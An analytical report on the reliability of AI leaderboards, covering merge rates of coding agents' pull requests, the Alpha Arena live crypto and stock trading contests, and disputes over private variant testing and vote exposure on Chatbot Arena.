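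Reweighting by task can't remove this effect, and repositories are harder to adjust for than tasks. Of the 392 repositories, 285 had received requests from only one of the five agents. If an agent has a high merge rate there, the data can't show whether the agent is good or the maintainers are lenient. The other 107 allow a direct comparison in principle, because agents that work in the same repository face the same maintainers. Ecosyste.ms' *OpenHands PR Arena* describes an unrelated project with a similar name that avoids the problem by having agents generate pull requests in pairs.

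### Rejections that aren't failures

Maintainers close pull requests for many reasons besides bad code. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent requests and found a clear failure by the agent, such as code that didn't pass its tests, in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as being duplicates or inactive. The remaining 33.1% were closed with no sign of why.

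The reasons for rejection differ enough between agents to affect a ranking. In the larger set from which Peralta and colleagues drew their sample, maintainers had rejected 46% of Devin's requests and 29% of Codex's. Of the rejections the researchers read, 24% of Devin's were clear failures, compared with 48% of Codex's. If the sample is typical, about 11% of Devin's requests and 14% of Codex's were clear failures. Counting unexplained rejections as failures too raises these figures to 25% and 24%. Either way, the agents' estimated failure rates differ by no more than about 3 points, while their rejection rates differ by 17.

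This may be too generous to Devin, which closes its own pull requests after a week of inactivity. Maintainers may have seen at a glance that some of them were poor and so ignored them.

Merges can also depend on human help. Peralta and colleagues read merged requests and found that reviewers had given feedback that led to revisions, or had added code themselves, in 29 of 49 requests from Copilot, 25 of 107 from Devin and 1 of 167 from Codex. Codex may have needed less correction, or its users may have corrected its work before opening the request.

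### What a merge shows about quality

The person who merges an agent's work is often the person who asked for it. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through their users' accounts, and those users made 81% of the merges themselves for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code. Copilot, Devin and Jules use bot accounts, so a different account always makes the merge, though it may still belong to the person who assigned the task.

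Of 306 merges that users made themselves, 209 happened within an hour, and 97% of those had no human comments. In one case, which PR Arena would count as a success, the owner of the audio project wavesurfer.js merged a Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was meant to save the results of a slow calculation for reuse, but for one kind of audio input, the code compared new data with a copy it never saved, so it repeated the calculation every time.

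Self-merging doesn't guarantee a high rate, however. Maintainers and users merged only 42% of Cursor's closed fixes, compared with 73% for both Codex and Claude Code, 50% for Copilot and 30% for Devin. A repository's history of merging agent requests predicted the outcome better than the content of the fix did. Acceptance rose from 33% in repositories that had merged few earlier agent requests to 84% in those that had merged nearly all of them. The repositories with high acceptance may be lenient, or their users may have learned which jobs to give an agent.

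To find out whether merged fixes worked, Qi and colleagues rebuilt 30 projects as they were before and after the fix and timed the same operation in both versions. They ran each version 12 times at each of three workload sizes. A fix passed if it made the operation at least 5% faster and reached any speed-up promised in the pull request. Eighteen passed, three gave a smaller gain than promised, and nine gave no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

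Qi and colleagues chose fixes that they could run in isolation and that came with changed tests, so a random sample of merged fixes might do better or worse than 18 in 30. They also tested 23 rejected fixes, with fewer runs and a looser standard. The promised gain appeared in six, partly in four and not at all in 13. The two results can't be compared directly because the standards differ, but maintainers clearly merged some fixes that didn't work and rejected some that did.

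Evidence on what happens after a merge is mixed. *What 33,000 Agentic Pull Requests Reveal* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a study in which named pieces of code that agents added survived for a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for those that people added. Agents may get more experimental work, as Vaughan notes, so quick replacement needn't mean the code was bad. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compares 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with as many from people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

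Both results pool the agents, so they can't be used to correct a ranking. To correct one, a tracker would need to count how many of each agent's merged pull requests maintainers later revert. A revert doesn't prove that the code was bad, since a project may change its plans, but counting reverts would reveal some of the mistakes that maintainers miss when they merge quickly.

### Merge rates and review in 2026

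The newer figures also reflect both competence and working habits. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* lists merge rates alongside the share of merged pull requests that a person other than the author had reviewed. The review figures cover May 7 to June 5, 2026, and include only repositories that belong to organisations or have at least ten stars.

| Agent | Merge rate | Merged requests with a human reviewer |
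|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 91.5% | 33.3% |
| Codex | 87.1% | 38.7% |
| Copilot | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Cursor | 66.4% | 87.5% |
| Devin | 61.3% | 41.7% |
| Jules | 43.3% | 37.5% |

Among the top four, the merge rate falls as the share of reviewed pull requests rises, perhaps because independent reviewers stop some changes that the agent's own user would have merged. But Devin and Jules had low rates of both review and merging, so review can't fully explain the differences.

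Jules had a merge rate of 93.0% in LogicStar's count and 43.3% here. Coding agents improved greatly over the period, so a decline in ability is unlikely to have caused such a large drop. Different counting methods or a change in how people used Jules more likely caused it.

By December, the rates for recent requests were 91.1% for Claude Code, 84.7% for Codex and 67.6% for Copilot. The order of these three agents and the difference in supervision hadn't changed since the spring. In July and August, Amplifying's *Autonomy* found a human reviewer on 79.5% of Copilot's merged requests, 44.4% of Claude Code's and 32% of Codex's in the same kinds of repositories.

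A fairer comparison would use only pull requests that someone independent had reviewed. The review figures don't allow this because they cover only merged requests, so they omit reviewed ones that maintainers rejected.

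## Alpha Arena: trading agents ranked on one short run

In Alpha Arena, the American startup Nof1 gives language models real money to trade and ranks them by their returns. An account balance shows directly what an agent gained or lost. A ranking by total merged pull requests, by contrast, can put the busiest agent first, and it depends on the people who merge them, some of whom accept almost anything. But each Alpha Arena agent trades through only one short stretch of market history, so even a large gap between two agents can be weak evidence of a difference in skill, because the leader may have been lucky.

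### The first season

Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each on October 18, 2025, and let them trade until November 3. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the setup. The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts let a trader bet on a price rising or falling. Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices, some technical indicators and the state of its account, and replied with an order or a decision to hold. It got no news and no record of its earlier decisions. All six used the same harness and prompt, so differences between harnesses can't explain the results.

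The agents could also use leverage, taking positions larger than their account balances. The limit was 20 times, according to Sina's Chinese news report *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

The profits, losses and fees below come from Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, which also gives the trade counts for Gemini and Claude. Qwen's trade count comes from Sina, and DeepSeek's comes from *Qwen Wins Alpha Arena AI Trading Battle* (Liana, 2025), a post on a software company's blog.

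| Agent | Profit or loss | Return | Trades | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +$2,232 | +22% | 43 | $1,654 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +$489 | +5% | 41 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 | −31% | 38 | – |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 | −45% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 | −57% | 238 | $1,331 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 | −63% | – | – |

The winner of Alpha Arena depended on the day it closed. On October 23, Qwen led with a gain of 32% to DeepSeek's 22%, and ShiZhen AI, in *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%*, was already attributing the results to factors such as trade frequency and risk control. By October 27, both agents had doubled their money. DeepSeek was in first place on October 31 with a gain of 46%, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, but Qwen had overtaken it when the contest ended on November 3.

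### How much 17 days can show

Investors often judge a trading record by its Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = average excess return / volatility of excess returns

Excess return is what an account earns above a safe investment such as Treasury bills, and volatility is the standard deviation of those returns. Both are normally yearly figures. Over several years, the average yearly return has a standard error of volatility / √years. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic:

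t = Sharpe ratio × √years

A t of about 2 is the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

| Yearly Sharpe ratio | t after 17 days | Time needed for t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 4 years |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1 year |
| 3 | 0.65 | 5 months |
| 9.3 | 2.0 | 17 days |

A Sharpe ratio of 3 would be outstanding for a professional fund, but 17 days of trading at that level would be hard to distinguish from luck. Measuring the account more often doesn't help. Hourly returns provide 24 times as many data points as daily ones, but the average gain is smaller relative to volatility over an hour than over a day, so the t-statistic stays the same.

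Leverage widens the gaps between agents' returns, so the gaps look like stronger evidence of skill than they are. Suppose the coins have a yearly volatility of 50% and an agent's positions average three times its account. The account's yearly volatility is then 150%, or about 32 percentage points over 17 days. If six equally skilled agents had independent results with this volatility, the best would finish about 82 points ahead of the worst on average. The actual gap, between Qwen and GPT-5, was 85 points. The 50% figure is a rough guess, but the calculation shows that the whole spread could have arisen without any difference in skill.

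Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, tested the same idea by simulating random trades in the six coins, with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the simulated runs did as well as the best model had done by October 27, when the leaders were near their peak. That figure makes the leader look better than it should, because it compares the best of six agents with a single random one. With six independent random agents, at least one would do that well about 47% of the time. By the end of the season, Ross saw no sign that any model was doing better than random trading.

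### Nof1's answer to the charge of luck

Nof1 acknowledged while the season was still running that early successes "may be the result of luck" and that rankings had varied between its own test runs. It said it didn't mean to name a permanent best trading model from one run. Its stated aims were to learn how models behave when they trade and to move AI research from exam-like tests towards real-world ones. It used real money because simulated trading leaves out some of the difficulties of carrying out orders.

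The company had more trust in the behaviour patterns it saw across several test runs. Claude rarely bet on falling prices, Qwen took the largest positions, and Gemini traded the most. Establishing such patterns takes less evidence than establishing a claim about profit, because an agent that bets on rising prices in nearly every trade shows that preference within days.

Despite these caveats, people treated the contest as a race. The prediction market Polymarket took bets on the biggest winner and the biggest loser.

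### Many trades and few independent bets

Many of an agent's decisions can depend on the same price move, so Gemini's 238 trades in 17 days should not be counted as 238 separate tests of skill. Nof1 published one of Claude's trades in detail. On October 19, Claude bought about $67,000 of bitcoin for an account of about $10,300. Over the next 16 hours, bitcoin rose 2.6% and the position gained $1,756, slightly more than the $1,743 that separated Qwen from DeepSeek at the end of the season. Claude reviewed the position 443 times during those hours and held it every time, and all 443 decisions depended on the same rise in price.

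Claude also held two other coins, ether and XRP, and was betting on all three to rise. Its plan for XRP was to get out if bitcoin fell below $105,000, which makes sense only if the two coins tend to fall together. The formula for pull requests from one repository applies here too. If an agent holds equal positions in six coins and each pair of coins has a correlation of 0.7, then

effective number of bets = 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.7) ≈ 1.3

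Trades made on the same day often depend on the same market move. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) therefore treats each day's decisions as one cluster when calculating errors. By that rule, no agent in the first season had more than about 17 clusters, however often it traded. The agents' results also weren't independent of one another, because all six traded the same coins over the same days.

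### What frequent trading costs

Extra activity can lift an agent in the rankings of HackerOne and OpenRouter, but in a trading contest it costs money. Suppose two agents with $10,000 accounts each hold $50,000 of bitcoin for a day in which the price rises by 1%. The exchange charges 0.05% of the position for each purchase or sale. The first agent buys once and sells once, so it gains $500, pays $50 in fees and keeps $450. The second makes the same bet but sells and immediately buys back every two hours, so it pays $600 in fees for 12 purchases and 12 sales and loses $100.

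In early test runs before the contest, the agents took small, quick profits that fees wiped out. Nof1 then changed the prompt to require an exit plan for every trade and to encourage fewer, larger positions. The number of trades an agent makes therefore depends partly on the prompt, not only on the model.

Fees explain less of the final ranking than you might expect from the number of trades, because they depend on position size. Qwen paid about $38 per trade and Gemini less than $6, so Qwen paid more in total despite making less than a fifth as many trades. Without fees, Gemini would still have lost about $4,300, so roughly three-quarters of its loss came from price moves. Liana attributes Qwen's win largely to how few trades it made, but Claude made even fewer and lost 31%.

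### Season 1.5

Nof1 held a second contest, Season 1.5, from November 20 to December 3, 2025. Eight models traded tokens that follow the prices of American technology stocks such as Nvidia and Tesla. Each model had four $10,000 accounts with different rules. One was a baseline, one enforced strict limits on losses, one showed the model how its rivals were doing, and one allowed more leverage. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit and that the accounts together lost about a third of their money.

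The ranking changed in the second season. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1, the only two models to make money in the first season, each had about $5,950 left shortly after the second season closed, according to AIgazine. GPT-5.1 had $8,912, while GPT-5 had finished last in the first season. A new model, Grok 4.20, came first with an overall return of 12%. The reversal could be due to luck, but it could also be due to Nof1 changing the assets and the rules, or to some companies entering newer models.

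Grok 4.20's result looks like stronger evidence of skill, because all four of its accounts made money and only two of the other 28 did. If the six profitable accounts had been spread at random across the models, one model would have had four of them about once in 300 contests. But Grok's four accounts traded the same stocks over the same two weeks, so a single trading habit that happened to suit that market could have made them all profitable. Most of the overall return also came from one account. Grok gained 34.6% when it could see its rivals' results, but AIgazine reports gains of only 0.5% to 3.7% under the other three sets of rules.

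The agents' behaviour in the second season only partly matched the first. Claude still mostly bet on rising prices, and Qwen still took large risks. But Qwen went from 43 trades in the whole first season to 1,418 under a single set of rules in the second. Grok made 158 trades under the same rules.

### Running the same agents again

Nof1 can't repeat either season, because each trading day happens only once. The usual alternative is a backtest, in which an agent trades on historical prices as if they were new. Backtests can be run many times, but a model may have learned from its training data what happened next. Wang asked the model GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

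Wang built a backtest that hides company names and dates to make such recall harder, and used it to run six models through three periods of the American stock market. These are the models' ranks by average return in the runs with hidden names:

| Model | 2026, rising market | 2022, falling market | 2020, crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 4 | 6 |
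| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 3 | 4 |

Five of the six models moved by at least three places between periods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed near the top, but it had only one run in each period. If the ranks were random, one of the six models would do at least as well about one time in nine.

Chance also had a large effect within a single period. Wang reran the same models in the same period with a different random seed, which in this benchmark changes the aliases that replace company names. The returns of two such runs differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. The Sharpe formula implies that after a year of trading, the 95% interval around a Sharpe ratio is about 3.9 units wide, which matches the median width Wang measured for the leaderboard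 entries. For 17 days the formula gives a width of about 18.

The ranking largely measured how far each agent had followed the market. In 2022, when the market fell by 18.6%, Claude Haiku 5.5 came first with a gain of 1.4% in an account that hardly moved with the market. Similar caution left it fifth in the other two periods. Wang split each return into two parts: one explained by the market and common investment styles, and a remainder, called alpha, that might reflect skill at picking stocks. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The models' trades did about as well as buying or selling a random stock from the same sector on the same day.

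Agents haven't shown much skill in other live contests either. According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading arenas and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two. With several models in each arena, one could easily make a profit by luck. AI Street reports that in Agent Market Arena, which combines several agent designs with several models, the design mattered more than the model and most agents struggled to beat buying and holding. Public contests may miss the best agents, though. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that readers shouldn't expect to hear about a strategy that works, because its owners will earn more by keeping quiet.

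Nof1 could learn more from each season by running many copies of every agent at once. This would show how much of a result comes from randomness in the model's choices, though it wouldn't remove the luck of the market. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes two fleets of agents and finds no sign that either could predict whether prices would rise or fall. In one fleet, 3,505 agents used the same model to trade their users' money in early 2026. Despite the fleet's size, the evidence on it comes from one market over three weeks. The other fleet traded from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money, and made a loss.

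In 2025 Nof1 wrote that it was close to finalising a second full season with more statistical rigour. According to Sina, its plans now include longer contests and a comparison with buying and holding. The season hadn't started by late November 2026.

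## Chatbot Arena: private variants and unequal exposure

Unlike a trading contest, which can't repeat a market day, Chatbot Arena can keep testing the same models indefinitely. Visitors type a request and vote between answers from two models, whose names are hidden until after the vote. The site turns the votes into Bradley-Terry ratings. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. By spring 2025, visitors had cast more than three million votes, enough to measure the popular models precisely.

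Companies could test several versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish the score of only one, and some companies' models got far more battles than others. Singh and colleagues examined both practices in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. A company can benefit by picking the luckiest of several equally good variants, picking a variant that really is better, or training its models on the arena's prompts. Fresh votes remove the gain from luck but not the other two, so the three gains need separate estimates.

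Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site. Willison notes that they disclosed this and explained that the study grew out of their own complaint that one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting too few battles. When they asked the organisers about it in November 2024, they learned that some companies were privately testing several variants.

### How the researchers found the private models

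Singh and colleagues assembled records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The site seems to have removed private battles before releasing its data, so the researchers couldn't use these records to find private tests. They therefore wrote a program that took part in 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. It asked both models who they were and who had trained them, then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The site discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the survey shouldn't have affected the ratings.

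The program found 64 private models that the researchers could assign to a provider, and 14 that they couldn't. Meta had 27, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta ran its tests just before releasing its Llama 4 models. A smaller survey of the site's separate leaderboard for requests with images found another 16 Meta variants, bringing Meta's total to 43.

A model's replies are imperfect evidence of who made it. One Nvidia model's replies identified it as Llama Nemotron, because Nvidia had built it on Meta's Llama, and replies from some of LMArena's own experimental models identified them as ChatGPT. A few of the 27 models attributed to Meta are known from only one or two replies, though the best documented one named Meta 73 times. The true number could be somewhat lower, or higher if the survey missed some. LMArena publicly disputed many of the paper's figures, but did not dispute the count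 of 27.

Private testing was common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

### Who knew about private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 1, 2024. The published policy (LMSYS, 2024) limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use, so a private variant could not appear there unless the company released it.

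In the same response, though, LMArena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants. Readers of the old policy could therefore learn that the site tested unreleased models, but not that one company could test dozens of them.

LMArena also denied giving large labs preferential treatment. It said that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large labs submitted more because they developed more. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

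Cohere's total is weaker evidence of equal access than it looks, because Singh and colleagues submitted four of these variants to the main leaderboard for the study, and Cohere had never tested a private variant there before. They found no private models from academic labs. The site may well have accepted anyone who asked, but that didn't help labs that didn't know they could ask.

### What luck adds to the best of 27

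If all 27 of Meta's variants were equally good, publishing only the highest rating would inflate it by about 2.0 standard errors through luck, based on the earlier best-of-N calculation. After 1,000 evenly matched battles per variant, the standard error is 11 points, so the gain would be about 22 points. After 3,000 battles, it would be about 13 points.

The two sides nearly agree on the size of this kind of luck. Singh and colleagues estimate a gain of 17.7 points for the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 battles each. Their approximation, standard error × √(2 ln N), overestimates the gain for small numbers of variants, and an exact calculation gives about 14. LMArena put the gain at around 11 points for the same number of tests and votes.

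Such gains can matter because neighbouring models often have nearly equal ratings. In the researchers' live test, four other models ranked between two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. LMArena objected that the copies' confidence intervals overlapped and that the researchers had left these intervals out. The researchers' May 2025 version includes them. The site had measured the model as accurately as it claimed to, but a company could still have moved up several places by publishing the copy that happened to score higher.

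LMArena argued that this advantage disappears quickly because released models keep collecting votes from new users. That is right as long as the votes keep coming. If the best of 27 equal variants had a 22-point advantage after 1,000 private battles, another 2,000 public battles would reduce it to about 7 points, even if the site kept counting the private votes. If the site counted only votes cast after release, the expected advantage would be zero. Until enough new votes come in, the rating is too high, and a new model may get most of its publicity in its first days.

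This gain is smaller on benchmarks where every variant answers the same questions, because the variants share some of the same luck. Yang and Chen (2026) use Meta's 27 variants as a reference point in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* They calculate that 27 related variants raise the lead needed for a convincing result only as much as 5 to 19 independent variants would, depending on how similar the related variants are.

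The number of hidden variants is usually unknown, so Yang and Chen ask how many a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being convincing. They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged models' scores on six benchmarks. Under their main assumptions, the top model's lead would still be convincing if its developer had secretly tested 13 to 17 variants, but not 27. Even assuming no hidden variants, only three of the 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers were convincing.

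On Chatbot Arena, different visitors judge each variant on different requests, so the random errors in the variants' scores are much less correlated. The 22-point figure for 27 equal variants therefore needs little reduction.

### The 100-point figure

Real variants are rarely identical. Developers may train them on different data or with different settings, and visitors may truly prefer some of them. The best of 27 variants then scores higher because of real differences as well as luck.

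The sharpest dispute was over the claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, which LMArena rejected. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the researchers drew the variants' scores from a bell curve without simulating any battles, so the result depended entirely on how wide they made the curve. LMArena also objected that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between models.

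The May 2025 version of the paper describes simulated battles and Bradley-Terry ratings. In the main text and appendix, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box still gives about 100 points for only ten. The two figures can't both be right under the same assumptions, because more variants can't produce a smaller gain. A 100-point gain from picking the best of ten would require the ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than luck alone produces after 1,000 battles.

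The two parts of the gain are easy to separate. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of t and each measured rating has a standard error of s, then for 27 variants

total gain ≈ 2.0 × √(t² + s²)

real share of the gain = t² / (t² + s²)

The appendix uses 20 points as an example of t. The table gives the average gain over a typical variant.

| Battles per variant | True spread (t) | Total gain | Real difference | Luck |
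|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 46 | 35 | 11 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

If the variants differ this much, most of the gain is real, at least by the standards of the arena's voters. Singh and colleagues treat the whole gain as bias and write that part of it never disappears, however many votes the site collects. That part remains because voters prefer the chosen variant. LMArena was therefore right that the simulation combined luck with real differences between variants, but its own estimate of 11 points covers only luck.

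Nobody outside Meta and the site knows how much the 27 variants differed, because their scores are private. In their other live test, the researchers submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly stronger on different benchmarks. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The difference has a standard error of about 17 points, so two equal models would end up at least 38 points apart only about 3% of the time. The two versions probably did differ, but one pair can't show how much variants usually differ.

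### Is it fair to pick the better variant?

LMArena defends the practice by saying that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". Developers have to choose among variants, and votes from thousands of people are a sensible guide. If a developer then releases the winning variant, its customers benefit too.

The comparison between companies is still uneven. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models and found that family A could rank higher even though family B was better on average, because family A's developer tested several variants and published the best, while family B's developer submitted only one. The published variant's rating may be accurate, but its rank no longer shows which company generally builds better models.

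The chosen variant is also better only at the kinds of tasks the arena's visitors bring and the kinds of answers they reward. The researchers point out that in a released sample of 33,000 conversations, no question mentioned Chaucer but dozens were about Star Trek. A business that wants a model to summarise contracts may not share these visitors' preferences.

The organisers first responded to the paper by saying that they publish only the score of the model a company releases, so the company can't simply report its highest score. Willison found this disappointing, because a company can test dozens of variants and then release the one with the highest score. He asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of those it didn't release. Readers could then estimate how much of a lead might be due to luck, and developers could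 still use the arena to choose a model.

### Who gets the battles

Chatbot Arena doesn't show all models equally often, and companies with many models there get a large share of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, about 68 times as much as leading academic and non-profit labs combined. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% in total.

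LMArena objected that the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when the site's own statistics showed 40.9%. The figures differ mainly because the 8.8% covers only models with permissive open-source licences and excludes open-weight models with more restrictive terms, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.5%, about two percentage points below LMArena's figure. This total is consistent with the conference slides by Singh and colleagues, which give 61.4% for proprietary models.

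It is not entirely clear what the 40.9% measures. In another post, LMArena wrote that over 40% of battles include an open model. Each battle has two models, so if the 40.9% is the same statistic, open models could have supplied as little as 20% of the answers.

The researchers also compared how often individual models appeared. On its busiest day, Google's most frequently shown model took part in 34% of the sampled battles, as did OpenAI's, compared with 22% for xAI's and 3.3% for the startup Reka's. These figures exaggerate the usual gap because Google had 25 models in the sample and Reka had one, which gave Google many more chances to record an unusually busy day. OpenAI's figure is for GPT-4.5 on the day after its release and comes from only 100 battles, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 25% to 44%.

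LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. In their paper on the site, Chiang and colleagues had proposed a different rule, which favours the pairs of models for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that the site was using this rule. Showing the leading models more often may please visitors, but it uses votes on models whose ratings are often already precise.

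Private variants add to a company's exposure. On March 12, 2025, three of Meta's private variants appeared 59 times in the 152 battles that the researchers sampled. Each battle has two answers, so these variants supplied about 19% of the answers in the sample.

### More battles don't raise a rating

Extra valid reports add points on HackerOne's boards, and extra use adds tokens on OpenRouter. Extra battles on Chatbot Arena don't raise a rating in this way, because losses count against a model as much as wins count for it.

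Suppose two models each have a true rating of 1200 and face opponents of the same strength. One plays 10,000 battles and the other 1,000. Both are expected to win half their battles, so both ratings are right on average.

| | 10,000 battles | 1,000 battles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rating | 1200 | 1200 |
| Standard error | 3.5 | 11 |
| Typical 95% interval | 1193 to 1207 | 1178 to 1222 |
| Chance of scoring 1215 or more | below 0.01% | about 9% |

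The less exposed model has an interval about three times as wide and is more likely to score too high by luck. A longer stay in the arena mostly makes a model's rating more accurate, although Willison suggested that it gives the model more chances to climb to the top.

This holds only if the number of battles doesn't depend on how the model is doing. If a company withdraws a variant after a bad start but lets a lucky one continue, the ratings of its remaining variants will be too high on average. The requests also have to stay similar over time, which they didn't on Chatbot Arena.

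### Models that stopped playing

Singh and colleagues report that the site had "silently deprecated" 205 of its 243 public models, by which they mean that the models took part in ten or fewer battles on average between March 3 and April 23, 2025. The site had officially listed 47 models as retired. The two groups must overlap, since 205 and 47 add up to more than 243. If all 47 are among the 205, the site had retired about 158 models without notice.

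Open models were somewhat more likely to be inactive, at about 88% compared with 80% of proprietary models. Most of the inactive models may simply have been out of date.

Retiring a model can distort ratings if visitors' requests change afterwards. The share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was good at Russian but retired in 2023 would have received few requests in Russian.

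Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on Task 1 but only 20% on Task 2. The battles were mostly Task 1 at the start and mostly Task 2 later. When they retired D halfway through, its rating depended mainly on Task 1, where it usually lost to B. As a result, D and A ranked too low, and B and C ranked too high. In another simulation with seven models, they prevented some models from meeting, and the ratings put four models in the wrong order.

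The simulations show that retiring models could damage a ranking, not that it did so on Chatbot Arena. Task results rarely reverse as sharply as they did between B and D. The researchers also didn't identify any real model that the site had ranked wrongly for this reason, or show that the site's models had split into groups that were never compared with each other.

LMArena agreed to explain its retirement rules more clearly and to mark retired models. Its successor now keeps a public list of them.

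### Training on the arena's prompts

Extra exposure is more valuable as a source of training data. A company that runs its own model receives every request the arena sends it. If another company hosts the model, its developer may have to ask the site for data and could get only 20% of its models' battles. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

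"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested the value of training on Arena conversations by comparing three versions of a small Cohere model, all trained for the same number of steps. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. Each version answered 500 difficult requests from ArenaHard, a test that the Arena team built from visitors' prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

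| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Relative gain | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | – | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 82% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 112% | 65.9% |

The reported gain of 112% is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this increase equals about 200 points against this opponent, roughly nine times what luck adds to the top score among 27 equally strong variants.

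LMArena objected that the 112% gain wasn't a result on Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 requests and no human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the arena's human rankings. But that correlation might not hold for models trained to do well on arena prompts, since the training could raise their scores from the automated judge more than their ratings from people. In the abstract of their published conference paper, the researchers confirm that the 112% gain was on ArenaHard. It is still unknown how much the same training would raise a rating based on human votes.

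Repeated prompts can explain only part of such a gain. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% if close matches count. If repeated prompts made up 9% of a model's battles, and it won all of those and half of the rest, it would win 54.5% overall, which is worth about 31 points. A larger gain would have to come from learning what kinds of requests visitors make and what kinds of answers they like.

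The researchers concluded from the stable scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, that arena data improves performance on the arena and little else. But training on conversations could make a model more helpful in other conversations without teaching it new facts. Comparing the three versions on requests from a different group of users would have been a better test. A company that already runs a popular chatbot would probably gain less from arena data than this small model did, since it has many similar requests of its own.

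### The current rules

Arena has since changed its rules, partly as it promised in 2025. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, openly allows every provider to test multiple variants before release if the site has capacity. An unreleased model gets an anonymous label and stays on the site until it has at least 1,000 votes or its developer withdraws it. Arena tells the developer the result privately and removes the model.

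If a developer releases a model that it previously tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model receives enough fresh votes. In 2025, LMArena planned to use such a label only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 fresh votes. The new rule covers every model tested anonymously, but it doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough.

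Companies have less freedom once a model is public. They can't pause or stop a public test, and Arena publishes the score when the test ends. They must also keep the model available for at least 30 days after launch. To get a score before the official release, a company must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and make that model public within two weeks.

Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Unreleased variants can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles and supply up to 40% of the answers. Arena still gives companies conversation data from these tests, which they can use for training.

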